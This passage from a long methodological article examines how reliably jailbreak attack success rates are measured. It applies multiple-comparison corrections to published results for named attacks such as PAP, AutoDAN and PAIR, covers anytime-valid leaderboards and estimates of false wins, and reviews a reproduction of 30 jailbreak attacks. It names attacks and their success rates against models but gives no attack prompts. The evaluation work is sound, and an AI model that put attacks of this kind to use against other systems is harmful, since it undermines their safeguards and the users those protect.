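Hidden variants therefore mattered only for the three remaining pairs of models. The third-ranked model's lead, at 1.81 standard errors, would no longer be significant if its developer had tried just three variants. The second-ranked model's lead, at 3.26, would still be significant with 27 variants, however they were correlated. The top model's lead, at 2.61, would still be significant with 27 variants only if every two variants had a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 once Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in their other inputs. In 12 families of related public models, the lowest correlation within each family ranged from 0.57 to 0.79. Whether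 the top model's lead is significant therefore depends on how correlated its variants were, which only its developer could know.

Nobody has shown that any developer tested 27 variants for this leaderboard, but its public records show that repeated submission was normal. Organisations submitted six models on average, and about 3% submitted at least 27. The method also assumes that the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any scores. It gives no guarantee if the developer used each score to design the next variant, which is the problem of reusing a test set.

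### What carries over to attack scores

The same arithmetic applies to attacks, but the gaps between them are often much larger than the gaps between neighbouring language models. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, which used 50 objectives per model and a language model as the judge, PAP succeeded on every objective against Vicuna, while the next-best attacks succeeded on 64%. Luck in the choice of objectives could hardly produce a 36-point lead, but selection can create leads as small as those on the other two models. DeepInception led by 50% to 46% against Qwen3, a difference of two objectives, and by 30% to 22% against Llama 2, a difference of four.

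Yang and Chen's approach can show roughly how large a lead needs to be, given the number of configurations tried. If a new attack scores 60% on 100 objectives, a rival scores 50%, and the correlation between all the scores involved is 0.5, the ten-point lead is about two standard errors. That is enough if the researchers tried one or two configurations, but not if they tried three. A lead of 70% to 50% is about four standard errors and would be enough even with more than 100 configurations. This kind of selection is therefore fairly unlikely to explain a lead of 20 points or more on 100 objectives, though an unfair response budget or a bad judge still could.

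Red-teaming papers are at a disadvantage compared with the leaderboards that Xu's team studied because their objective sets are often smaller than SWE-bench Verified and evaluators can easily try more configurations. A company needs to train each new model variant, whereas a red-teamer may only need to change a template or a setting. A search over 36 configurations, like the one by Maple and colleagues, is a modest experiment, and a table that shows only the best configuration omits the results of the other 35.

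Attack configurations may also be less alike than sibling models, which would make the inflation worse. Maple's team ran three PAIR templates on Mistral-7B, and their union coverage was 88%. If the templates had succeeded independently, it would have been about 93%. With one round per template, the actual coverage was 48%, and independence would have given 49%. These small gaps suggest that the templates' successes were only weakly correlated.

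In the results for another attack, however, failures overlapped far more than independence would predict. Six closely related configurations on the same model had success rates between 49% and 81%. If their failures had been independent, all six would have failed together on about one objective in 1,000, but they did so on five out of 100, probably because those five were hard for every configuration. A single assumed correlation therefore won't suit all attacks, and other researchers can measure the correlation only if authors publish results for each objective and configuration.

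With such results, an evaluator could apply the resampling method to attack configurations instead of models. The evaluator would also have to choose whether to resample single objectives or whole categories of harm. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on 57 academic subjects. The order of the models looked certain when they treated every answer as a separate observation. But when they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range of subjects, many ranks overlapped, and three different models could have been fourth. Categories of harm may behave like subjects. An attack that leads on a list of cyber and chemical objectives might not lead on a list with other categories, and resampling single objectives would not account for that uncertainty.

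The Arena's remedy does not work well for a fixed list of objectives. New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on an Arena score, but an attack that happens to suit a list of 100 objectives keeps that advantage until the list changes.

Picking the highest score also favours configurations whose failed attacks the judge often marks as successful. Their advantage will persist even on new objectives if the same judge grades them.

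A configuration's score on the objectives that the author used to choose it also measures the wrong quantity. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that when people tune a system on benchmark questions, they should measure how well the whole procedure works, including the tuning. For an attack, this would be the average ASR on new objectives when someone searches for a good configuration with a given amount of effort and then uses what they find. By this measure, having many configurations helps a method only to the extent that the search finds one that really is better. Zhang's team estimates a similar quantity by fixing a shortlist of candidates, then repeatedly splitting a separate set of questions in two. They use one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score the result. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of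 multiple-choice questions, reporting the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

FAR.AI's leaderboard is less exposed to this bias than one that reports each attack's best score, because its price depends on how many of 1,000 random variants passed a threshold. Some variants can still pass by luck, but the result doesn't depend on the luckiest one.

On boards that rank models by ASR, the top model is the one with the lowest ASR, so the winner's curse probably makes its score too low rather than too high. If ten models each have a true ASR of 5% on 100 objectives, the lowest measured ASR will average about 2%. A reader would then conclude that the leading model is more than twice as safe as it is.

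## Correcting for many comparisons

Evaluators can account for luck by estimating how much it has inflated the top score or by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. If an evaluator runs eight independent tests at the 5% level on attacks that don't help, the chance of at least one false positive is about 34%. Several standard corrections reduce this chance, and they differ in which kind of error they limit.

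### Two error rates

A family is the set of comparisons that an evaluator treats as one group when limiting errors. Write m for the number of comparisons in the family, R for the number declared significant, and V for the number of those that are false positives. The evaluator knows m and R but not V. The two usual error rates are:

- Family-wise error rate (FWER) = probability that V is at least 1
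- False discovery rate (FDR) = expected value of V/R, counting V/R as 0 when R is 0

If an evaluator controls the FDR at 5% and declares 40 attacks better than a baseline, about two of the 40 may be false positives, on average. Controlling the FWER at 5% is much stricter, because at least 95% of such studies would then contain no false positives.

The FWER and the FDR are equal when no attack works, because every significant result is then false. Otherwise the FDR is less than or equal to the FWER, so a procedure that controls the FWER also controls the FDR.

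### Four procedures

Each procedure starts from the p-values and a chosen error level α, here 5%. In the notation below, p(1) is the smallest p-value, p(2) is the next smallest, and so on up to p(m).

The simplest procedure takes its name from Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, who published the inequality behind it in 1936:

1. Divide α by m.
2. Declare a comparison significant if its p-value is at most α/m.

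Each comparison without a real difference then has at most an α/m chance of a false positive, and there are at most m such comparisons, so these chances add up to at most α. The chance of at least one false positive is never more than this sum, so the Bonferroni procedure controls the FWER however the tests depend on each other.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed how to get the same guarantee with looser thresholds:

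1. Compare p(1) with α/m, p(2) with α/(m − 1), and so on, until the last comparison faces α itself.
2. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.
3. Declare everything before that point significant.

To see why this works, suppose k of the comparisons involve no real difference. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least k comparisons remain, so the threshold is at most α/k. A false positive therefore requires one of their k p-values to fall below α/k, and by Bonferroni's argument the probability of that is at most α. Holm's procedure also works however the comparisons depend on each other, and it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's.

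Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) introduced the FDR in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, along with a procedure to control it:

1. Find the largest i for which p(i) is at most iα/m.
2. Declare p(1) to p(i) significant, including any that missed their own thresholds.

One correction limits the estimated share of false positives among significant results. If m comparisons are tested and those with p-values below t count as significant, the expected number of false positives is at most about mt. If i comparisons pass, this share is estimated as mt/i, so keeping it at or below α requires t to be at most iα/m.

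The guarantee holds for independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which tests tend to err in the same direction. They also gave a version for any dependence:

1. Replace α with α/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m).
2. Run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with this smaller value.

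For eight comparisons, the sum is about 2.72, so the thresholds are a little over a third as high.

### Eight attacks on Vicuna

Nguyen and colleagues' results for Vicuna, as graded by their language-model judge, serve as an example. Plain requests succeeded on 12 of 50 objectives, and each of the eight attacks succeeded on between 3 and 50. The team did not claim that any difference was statistically significant, so the tests below are an illustration and not a check on its claims.

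A pooled z-test divides the gap between two proportions by the standard error they would have if both shared one true rate. For the attack ICA, which succeeded on 22 objectives, the shared rate is 34/100, so

z = (0.44 − 0.24) / √(0.34 × 0.66 × 2/50) ≈ 2.11,

which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.035. "Two-sided" means that the test looks for a difference in either direction. The table lists the p-values in order, with the threshold that each procedure sets at that position. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0063 throughout.

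| Attack | Successes (plain requests: 12) | p-value | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 50 | < 0.0001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0023 |
| AutoDAN | 32 | < 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.0046 |
| Rewriting | 32 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.0069 |
| Low-resource languages | 3 | 0.012 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.0092 |
| ICA | 22 | 0.035 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.0115 |
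| PAIR | 17 | 0.27 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.0138 |
| GCG | 17 | 0.27 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.0161 |
| DeepInception | 16 | 0.37 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.0184 |

Without correction, five differences have p-values below 0.05. In one of them, the low-resource language attacks did worse than plain requests. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four of the five, including that loss, and the other three procedures keep only PAP, AutoDAN and rewriting. ICA's 20-point win is not significant under any of the four procedures.

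The loss is probably real, since many of the responses to these attacks only restated the request in English. But calling it significant under Benjamini–Hochberg relies on the procedure's assumption about dependence. All eight comparisons share one baseline, so an unlucky run of plain requests would make every attack look better at once. This is positive dependence, but Benjamini and Yekutieli's proof for such cases covers one-sided tests and does not automatically extend to two-sided ones.

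The z-test is an approximation. Fisher's exact test instead treats the combined total of 34 successes for ICA and the plain requests as fixed, and calculates how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly as 22 to 12. This gives p = 0.057, so ICA's win is not significant even before correction. The loss has p = 0.023, just under its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.025. The conclusions from the four procedures do not change.

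Both tests are unpaired. A paired test would be better, because every method faced the same 50 objectives, but it needs results for each objective and the paper gives only totals. Those totals are compatible with very different paired results. If ICA succeeded on all 12 objectives where the plain request did, plus ten more, an exact paired test would give p = 0.002, and ICA's advantage would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction. If ICA and the plain request had no successes in common, p would be 0.12.

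The methods were also allowed different numbers of responses. Each plain request got one, while PAIR could collect up to nine and rewriting up to 25. Rewriting's tiny p-value is therefore evidence only that rewriting with many tries beats asking once. Correction removes ICA's win, but that comparison is one of the fairer ones in the table because ICA, like the plain requests, had one response per objective.

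### Who decides what belongs to the family

The evaluator usually chooses which comparisons belong to the family, and that choice can decide whether a result is significant. If DeepInception had been left out of the study, the Vicuna family would have seven comparisons instead of eight, and the fifth Benjamini–Hochberg threshold would rise from 0.0313 to 0.0357. ICA's 20-point win has a p-value of 0.0348, so it would become significant with no change in ICA's own data.

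Adding comparisons can have the same effect. With two more attacks that obviously worked, ICA would rank seventh of ten and just meet the new threshold of 0.035. An author could therefore make a doubtful result significant by adding attacks that are known to work. Bonferroni doesn't have this weakness, because each added comparison lowers its threshold.

The result also depends on whether the tests are one-sided or two-sided. An evaluator who cares only about wins might choose one-sided tests, which would halve ICA's p-value to 0.017 and move the low-resource loss to the bottom of the list. ICA would then rank fourth and pass its Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 0.025. One-sided tests are reasonable if the evaluator chose them in advance.

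A larger family of comparisons does not always change the conclusions. Adding the same eight attacks on Llama 2 and Qwen3 brings the total to 24 comparisons, but the conclusions about Vicuna stay the same under all four procedures.

A sensible rule is to include in the family every comparison that could have supported the claim. If a win for any of eight attacks, on any of three models, under any of three judges, would have supported it, the family has 72 comparisons, even if the abstract mentions only one. The rule also covers forking paths, where the other tests were never run. If the paper lists every p-value, readers who disagree with its choice of family can apply their own correction.

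Neuhof and Benjamini treat the choice of hypotheses and error rate as part of the claim. On a board of 19 attacks, a claim about one attack's rank involves comparing it with the other 18, while a claim about the whole ranking involves 171 pairs, or 342 tests if each direction counts separately.

The result for each attack is a range of possible ranks, with 1 as the best. The range starts at one plus the number of attacks shown to be better and ends at the total number of attacks minus the number shown to be worse. On the Vicuna scores, one-sided z-tests in both directions for every pair, corrected with Holm's procedure, put PAP first and low-resource languages last. ICA is fourth by score, but its rank could be anywhere from second to seventh.

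An evaluator can also test whether a lead exceeds a margin that matters in practice. Neuhof and Benjamini use two percentage points as an example. When the list of objectives is long, this keeps the evaluator from declaring a winner because of a real but trivial difference.

### Screening many attacks and defending one claim

The FDR suits screening. A red team with 200 configurations might want a shortlist to test again on new objectives. Following up a false lead takes some extra runs, but missing a real one could leave a weakness undiscovered, so a shortlist in which about one entry in 20 is false is acceptable.

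The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the appropriate rate to control when a paper claims that its attack beats every rival, because a single false win makes that claim wrong. The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over the whole list of wins, so an FDR of 5% does not limit each win's chance of being false to 5%. Wins that barely passed are more likely to be false than those with the strongest evidence. An author who controls the FDR over 40 comparisons and then builds the abstract around the most surprising one loses most of the protection against a false claim.

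Correction is needed when a claim requires only one significant result out of several, not when it requires all of them. Suppose the author named one attack in advance and promised to claim superiority only if it beat all seven rivals. Each test can then use the full 5% significance level. The claim is false if any rival is at least as good, and the attack has at most a 5% chance of passing the test against that rival, so the chance of a false claim is also at most 5%.

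### The cost in power

The main objection to correction is that it hides real differences. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that reducing false positives this way increases missed findings, and that researchers should not assume by default that chance explains what they see.

For Vicuna, an attack needs at least 22 successes out of 50 to differ significantly from 12 out of 50 at the 5% level in the z-test. A Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons raises that minimum to 26, increasing the required lead from 20 percentage points to 28.

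The evaluator can make up for the lost power with a longer list of objectives. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting the same true difference takes about 63% more objectives for eight comparisons than for one, and about 2.4 times as many for 100. The required number grows slowly with the number of comparisons, but red-teaming lists are often short. Planning fewer comparisons reduces the number of objectives needed, and pairing usually recovers some power without adding any.

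Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared 11 approaches, including no correction, in simulations for the evalstats software package. The simulations covered 3 to 20 systems, all scored on the same items. He measured false positives by how often a procedure declared any difference when there was none, and power by how often it showed that the truly best system differed from every other one. The results below are for success-or-failure scores, the kind an ASR uses.

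| Procedure | Any false positive, simulated data | Best system identified, simulated data | Best system identified, real benchmark data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 15.1% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 14.3% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 2.5% | 26.0% | 15.3% |

The choice of procedure makes a difference of at most five points. Even the most powerful one usually fails to identify the best system, so a better correction cannot replace more data. The 2.5% for Benjamini–Hochberg comes from cases without any real differences, where the false discovery rate and the FWER coincide. The FWER can be higher when some differences are real, so the 2.5% does not show that the procedure controls it.

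All the procedures produce false positives less often than the 5% they allow. Bonferroni's rate is 0.2% with 15 items and 2.6% with 100, partly because small counts can take only a few distinct values and partly because the comparisons overlap.

Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by ruling out impossible combinations of ties. If attacks A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both. After finding one difference among three attacks, the evaluator knows that at most one of the other two comparisons can be a true tie, so each can be tested at the full 5% level, where Holm would start with 2.5%. The Romano–Wolf procedure accounts for the overlap between comparisons that comes from testing all the systems on the same items. It resamples the items many times and records how large the biggest difference gets by chance.

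Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf procedure for 30 or more items and Shaffer's for fewer. He makes an exception when any system has fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures, because Romano–Wolf can then produce too many false positives. The exception applies to the Vicuna results, since PAP never failed and the low-resource attacks succeeded only three times. For these results, Shaffer's procedure would give the same thresholds as Holm's, because any combination of the eight attacks could be equal to the baseline.

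### Leaderboards that keep changing

The procedures described so far assume that the evaluator checks the results once, after a planned number of objectives. But leaderboard operators check them many times, and may stop when the order seems clear and continue when it seems close. Each check is another chance to find a false difference.

Holm's correction adjusts for the number of models compared, but not for repeated checks of the ranking. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. With Holm's correction at 5%, the ranking contained a false claim at some point in 30% of runs under one standard paired test and 51% under another. When they checked the ranking only once, at a planned point, the same tests produced false claims in less than 4% of runs.

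An anytime-valid method limits the chance of ever making an error, however often the evaluator looks and whatever makes them stop. The main tool is the e-process, which is easiest to understand as a gambler's wealth. To test whether attack A is better than attack B, the gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fraction λ of their current wealth on A before each new objective:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (A's result − B's result)).

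A result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With λ = 0.25, the wealth grows by a quarter when only A succeeds, shrinks by a quarter when only B succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected wealth never exceeds 1, no matter when the gambler stops. Ville's inequality (1939) then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the evaluator can declare A better as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

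This protection can require more data. In the earlier paired example, one attack succeeded alone on 17 objectives and its rival alone on 5. The resulting p-value, below 0.02, would let an evaluator who had planned a single look declare a winner. Khosravi and Huo average the wealth of five gamblers who bet fractions from 0.03 to 0.5. On those results, the average would end at about 9.7, less than half of the 20 needed, so an evaluator who had been watching throughout would need more objectives unless the average had passed 20 earlier.

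With several models, each ordered pair has its own wealth. The average of several e-processes on the same items is also an e-process, no matter how they depend on each other. Khosravi and Huo use this to test whole rankings. They start with every possible order of the models, including ties, and discard an order when the average of the wealths that should have stayed small under it is 20 or more. They then report only what all the remaining orders share. In the simulation with six equal models, this method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs.

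They also applied the method to 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Among the top 20 models, it had established half of the real differences on the knowledge test MMLU by halfway through the items, but none on the science test ARC-Challenge. At a planned look halfway through, it roughly matched or beat the strongest conventional procedure on five of six benchmarks, but conventional procedures found more differences at earlier planned looks.

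The method allows for repeated looks at the results, but it requires the list of models to be fixed at the start, which is the more serious limitation for a red-teaming board.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses repeated runs of the whole benchmark. In simulations of ten models over 100 runs, Holm-corrected t-tests repeated after every run produced a false claim in 21% to 30% of cases, while the paper's method produced none. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, nine of 20 single-run rankings differed from the 20-run ranking. The method's guarantee applies to average performance on the listed items, so it covers variation between runs but not the choice of objectives.

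Gao and colleagues also allow a benchmark to grow. When the operator adds items, every wealth resets to 1, and the new version gets its own share of the total error allowance. The shares must add up to no more than 5%. New models can join as long as their inclusion doesn't depend on the results. An operator would break this condition by running an attack privately and listing it, with those same runs, only if it did well.

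The standard procedures can't set a threshold without knowing m, which is unknown if new attacks may keep arriving forever. *Online* testing gives each new hypothesis a threshold without needing to know how many will follow. One simple scheme uses thresholds that shrink with the square of the entry number and add up to 5%. The first attack then faces a threshold of 3%, but the tenth faces 0.03%, so later attacks need much stronger evidence.

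In 2008, Foster and Stine proposed a more generous approach called alpha-investing. The evaluator starts with an error budget, uses part of it on each test and regains some with each discovery. *e-GAI* (2025), which extends this approach, notes that the usual versions guarantee control of the FDR only when p-values are independent or positively dependent. Attacks tested on the same objectives may not meet that condition. Versions based on e-values, which measure evidence in the same units as the gambler's wealth, can work without it. In these versions, a result counts as a discovery when its e-value is at least one divided by the current threshold (*SCORE*, 2026). At a threshold of 0.03%, an attack would need an e-value of more than 3,000.

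*Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) mentions platform clinical trials as a practical use of online testing. These trials can add new treatments while they are running, and a leaderboard that accepts new attacks has much the same structure. But unlike a trial's organisers, who know every treatment they tested, a leaderboard's operator may see only what authors choose to submit.

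### Errors that correction leaves in place

The most obvious gap in these corrections is that they don't account for unreported tries. Suppose eight attacks are all useless, but one submitter privately tried 30 configurations of an attack and submitted the best. Bonferroni allows each attack about a 0.3% chance of a false win. With 30 independent tries, this attack's chance is about 9%, which exceeds the 5% allowed for all eight attacks combined.

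Correction also doesn't remove bias in the judge. With 1,000 objectives per model, the false 14-point gap between two equally vulnerable models in the earlier example would still be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million comparisons.

Arawjo tested this problem on real data by giving the same items to different automated judges and treating their scores as if they came from different systems. There was no true difference, but an ordinary paired t-test found one in 79% of cases. This was a deliberately harsh test, since most evaluators use one judge for all systems. The rate fell to about 5% with prediction-powered inference, which uses a random sample of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and remove it:

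corrected average = judge's average on all items + (human average − judge's average on the labelled items).

He sets a minimum of 15 human labels and recommends 30. High agreement between the judge and humans was not a safe alternative. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk of false positives was highest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect.

Finally, correction changes which differences count as significant but leaves the estimates as they were. A strict threshold can even make the published estimates more exaggerated. For example, an attack with a true success rate of 40% on Vicuna has a lead of 16 points over the 24% measured for plain requests. Under Bonferroni, it would need at least 26 successes out of 50 to be significant, which is a lead of at least 28 points. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry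 About Multiple Comparisons*, prefer multilevel models, which pull all the estimates towards their common average, the noisiest ones furthest. This reduces exaggerated leads directly, but the model still has to include every configuration the author tried.

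## How many published wins could be noise

Nobody appears to have measured what share of published red-teaming wins are false. Measuring this directly would require retesting a large sample of reported wins on new objectives, with new runs and a judge that people had checked.

The closest study is about benchmarks where a language model judges ordinary answers. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) collected 53 published improvements in win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers a system's answer to a rival's. The median improvement was seven points. Anand then estimated the minimum detectable difference, the gap that two equally good systems would exceed only 5% of the time. It is about ten points with one judge and the 500 or 805 prompts of two popular benchmarks, and 37 of the 53 improvements (70%) were smaller than that. With two judges, 27 (51%) were smaller than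 the corresponding minimum.

An improvement below this threshold can still be real. If every improvement in a field were a real five-point gain, all of them would fall below it. Anand derived the threshold from a small experiment (12 systems, 24 prompts and four judges), so it applies only roughly to other papers' results. The 70% figure doesn't apply to red-teaming, where attacks often differ by far more than seven points.

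### Three scenarios

Without a measurement, one can at least work out what the share depends on:

- false wins = chance of winning by luck × number of comparisons without a real advantage
- true wins = power × number of comparisons with a real advantage
- share of wins that are false = false wins / (false wins + true wins)

Suppose researchers compare a new attack with an older one 200 times, using a different pair each time. They announce a win when a one-sided test gives p < 0.05, so a new attack that is exactly as good as the older one has a 5% chance of winning by luck. The scenarios below are illustrations rather than estimates, because nobody knows how many new attacks are truly better.

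| Scenario | True wins | False wins | Share of wins that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of methods truly better, power 50% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 50% of methods truly better, power 50% | 50 | 5 | 9% |
| 10% truly better, each comparison the best of ten independent tries | 20 | 72 | 78% |

In the 10% scenario, 20 methods are better and half of them win, which gives 10 real wins. The other 180 have no advantage, but 5% of them win anyway, which adds 9 false wins. If half of the 200 methods were better, the same test with the same power would produce 5 false wins, because only 100 methods would have no advantage. A reader who sees just the published wins can't tell which case applies.

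Unreported tries raise the share of false wins the most. With ten independent tries, a useless attack's chance of at least one lucky win rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Nearly all of the better attacks now win too, but there are only 20 of them. Tries on the same objectives overlap, which reduces the problem somewhat. If the scores had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of a lucky win would be about 25%, and about 71% of the wins would still be false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share, but only if authors report every try.

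A two-sided test at the 5% level would halve the number of false wins in the 10% scenario. It would also lower the power to about 38%, leaving 37% of the wins false. If many new attacks are worse than their rivals instead of equal to them, there are fewer false wins than the table shows.

John Ioannidis made this kind of calculation famous in 2005, when he applied it to medical research. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, reports that when large projects repeated published studies in psychology, social science and preclinical cancer biology, replication rates and effect sizes were well below those of the original studies. This fits earlier warnings about low power and flexible analysis. Red-teaming has the same two weaknesses, but its effects are often much larger than those in psychology, so its share of false wins could be lower.

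### How much power a short list gives

Tests on short lists of objectives often have less than 50% power. The table shows the chance that an unpaired one-sided test at the 5% level will detect a true lead over a rival with an ASR of 50%.

| True lead | 50 objectives | 100 objectives | 400 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 13% | 17% | 41% |
| 10 points | 26% | 41% | 89% |
| 20 points | 66% | 90% | over 99% |

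On 100 objectives, a new attack needs a true lead of about 12 percentage points to have a 50% chance of a statistically significant win. A paired test would usually require a smaller lead.

Longer lists of objectives solve only part of the problem. If only 10% of methods are truly better, nine of 29 wins (31%) would still be false even with perfect power, because 5% of the useless methods pass the threshold however many objectives there are. Reducing that share further requires a stricter threshold. With a 1% threshold and perfect power, about 8% of the wins would be false.

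### How often papers test at all

The scenarios assume that every win has passed a significance test, but most red-teaming papers don't run one. Machado and colleagues surveyed 40 papers from 2022 to 2025, 24 of them from 2024. By the team's stricter count, only two of the 40, or 5%, used statistics. That count excludes one paper that used them to study privacy leaks and another that measured agreement between human annotators.

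Even that may be generous, because the remaining two papers report precision and recall. These measure how accurately a classifier labels responses, but they don't show whether a gap between two attacks is larger than chance would produce. However, some of the 40 papers introduce test sets, a vulnerability scanner or a training method, so the figure is only a rough guide to papers that announce a new attack.

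The survey accompanied the experiment in which Machado's team switched parts of the prompt on and off for seven models. A judge scored each response for harm from 1 to 5. The team compared the scores with Mann–Whitney tests, which check whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Under one attack, removing the system message significantly changed the scores for four of the six models with complete data. The ASR rose for three and fell for the fourth. The team describes no correction for multiple tests, but all four differences would remain significant after Holm's correction for these six tests.

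Without a test, luck can produce many more false wins. If authors announced a win whenever their attack scored higher than its rival, an equally good attack would win about half the time. With real advantages of the same size as before, 83% of wins would be false if 10% of methods were truly better, and 34% if half were. Actual practice is probably less extreme, since few authors would build a paper on a lead of one objective.

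Some recent papers test their results for statistical significance. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences that act on the prompt before the model answers, uses two-proportion tests and reports each difference in percentage points. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compares its system with each baseline over repeated runs, reports p < 0.001 on every measure, and concludes that its improvements are not "artifacts of favorable sampling". Repeated runs can rule out favourable random seeds as the explanation, but they can't rule out a favourable set of tasks.

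Significance testing can show that public data support only part of a claim. Beyer and colleagues reanalysed OpenAI's results for o1 and found that the gap on harmful requests was significant but the gap on harmless ones was not. If both measured gaps were exactly right, a repeat with the same number of new requests of each kind would find both significant only about 28% of the time. OpenAI would have needed about 800 harmless requests, instead of 250, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap on them.

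The significant gap also depended on the automated judge. With human labels, reported in an appendix to OpenAI's paper, o1 scored 92% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90%, which shrinks the gap from almost nine points to two. This is one example, it compares models instead of attacks, and OpenAI had larger internal datasets. It shows how little a few hundred public prompts can establish, but not how often published claims are wrong.

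### Thirty attacks reproduced

There is also evidence that published scores are mostly accurate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng et al., 2026) used AI agents to turn papers on 30 attacks into working code. Official code was available for 22 of the attacks, and only the text of the paper for the other eight. Each attack was run on the dataset and target model from its paper, with the same judge where feasible. The reproduced ASR averaged 0.26 points higher than the published ASR. If researchers had mostly published their luckiest runs, the reproductions should have scored lower.

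Differences in opposite directions partly cancel out in the average. Single reproductions ranged from 16 points below the published score to 20 points above it. The mean absolute gap was 5.7 points, and six of the 30 attacks differed from their published scores by more than ten points. Half of the published scores were 90% or higher, where there is less room for random variation.

The reproductions were not blind to the published scores. One agent read the whole paper and wrote a plan, a second wrote code from the plan, and a third checked the code against the plan. After the first full evaluation, the system compared the reproduced ASR with the published one. If the reproduction was more than ten points too low, another agent looked for differences in the code that could explain the shortfall and revised the code. The system kept the new version if it scored at least as high as the old one.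 It did not look for differences or revise the code when a reproduction scored more than ten points too high.

Six attacks went through this extra revision. By the paper's averages, their shortfall shrank from 16.2 to 7.6 points. Undoing that improvement would move the overall average from +0.26 to about −1.5 points. The one-sided rule therefore made the agreement look somewhat better, but not by enough to hide a large general inflation.

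A more serious limitation is that the reproductions used the same prompts. Suppose an author tries many templates on 50 objectives and keeps one that succeeds on 45 of them, although it would succeed on only 75% of new objectives. Anyone who runs that template on the same 50 objectives will get about 90% again, because the author chose it for its success on them. Such a reproduction can expose an invented number, a coding error or a lucky seed, but not an attack fitted to the test objectives or luck in which objectives were included.

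The judge will probably also repeat its mistakes in the reproduction, such as counting a certain kind of evasion as a success.

The gap between two attacks' scores is also harder to reproduce than either score alone. The 30 deviations have a standard deviation of about eight points, so if two attacks' deviations are independent, the gap between their scores will typically change by about 11 points. SCP and QueryAttack, two attacks in the study, used the same dataset, target model and judge model. Their papers reported 91.8% and 82.2%, but the reproductions scored 80% and 84%, which reverses the order. SCP had no official code, so a missing detail may explain its drop. But WordGame's 55-point lead over DeepInception in the same setting hardly changed.

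Details missing from a paper can greatly change the ASR of a reproduced attack. When Fang and colleagues reproduced five attacks with and without the official code, the code raised the average ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%. The papers had reported 77.0%. The team chose these five partly because they had shown large gains, so the typical effect is probably smaller. In another test, replacing the model that wrote the plan cut one attack's ASR from 100% to 46%. An author who reimplements a rival's attack from its paper could weaken it by this much without noticing and then report a win, and repeating the runs would not reveal the mistake.

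### Wide gaps and narrow leads

Chance often produces narrow leads but rarely wide ones. If two attacks each have a true ASR of 50%, the new one will lead by at least five points on 100 objectives about 24% of the time, but by at least 20 points only about 0.2% of the time. The 180 useless attacks in the 10% scenario would produce nine significant wins but, on average, fewer than one lead of at least 20 points. Counting only leads of that size would cut the share of wins that are false from 47% to about 15%, even if the better attacks had true leads of only 12 points. Larger true leads would reduce the share further.

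This is why short lists can be good enough for some purposes. Beyer and colleagues generally want larger datasets, but they accept that a small one can show that a new approach is useful if the effect is large enough. They cite a study whose attacks reached very high ASRs on 50 requests.

Even a wide gap can come from a biased judge, an unequal response budget or a badly configured rival. Maple and colleagues cite a paper in which changing one setting of an attack raised its ASR against Claude 2 from 24% to 74%.

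Even a real lead on one target model may not hold on another. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks against ten models with a single judge. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many independent variants averaged 50.9%, while attacks that refine their prompts using the target's responses averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4 the order was reversed, with the sampling attacks averaging 45.0% and the refining attacks 71.5%.

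## Reusing the same test set: what machine-learning benchmarks showed

Rerunning a published attack on its original objectives cannot show whether its author fitted the attack to those objectives. An author can do this without noticing, by running an attack, reading the failures, revising the method and running it again on the same objectives. The next author then starts from whichever version scored best. Machine-learning researchers have reused test sets in this way for years, and several teams have checked how this reuse affected the results.

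### What adaptive overfitting is

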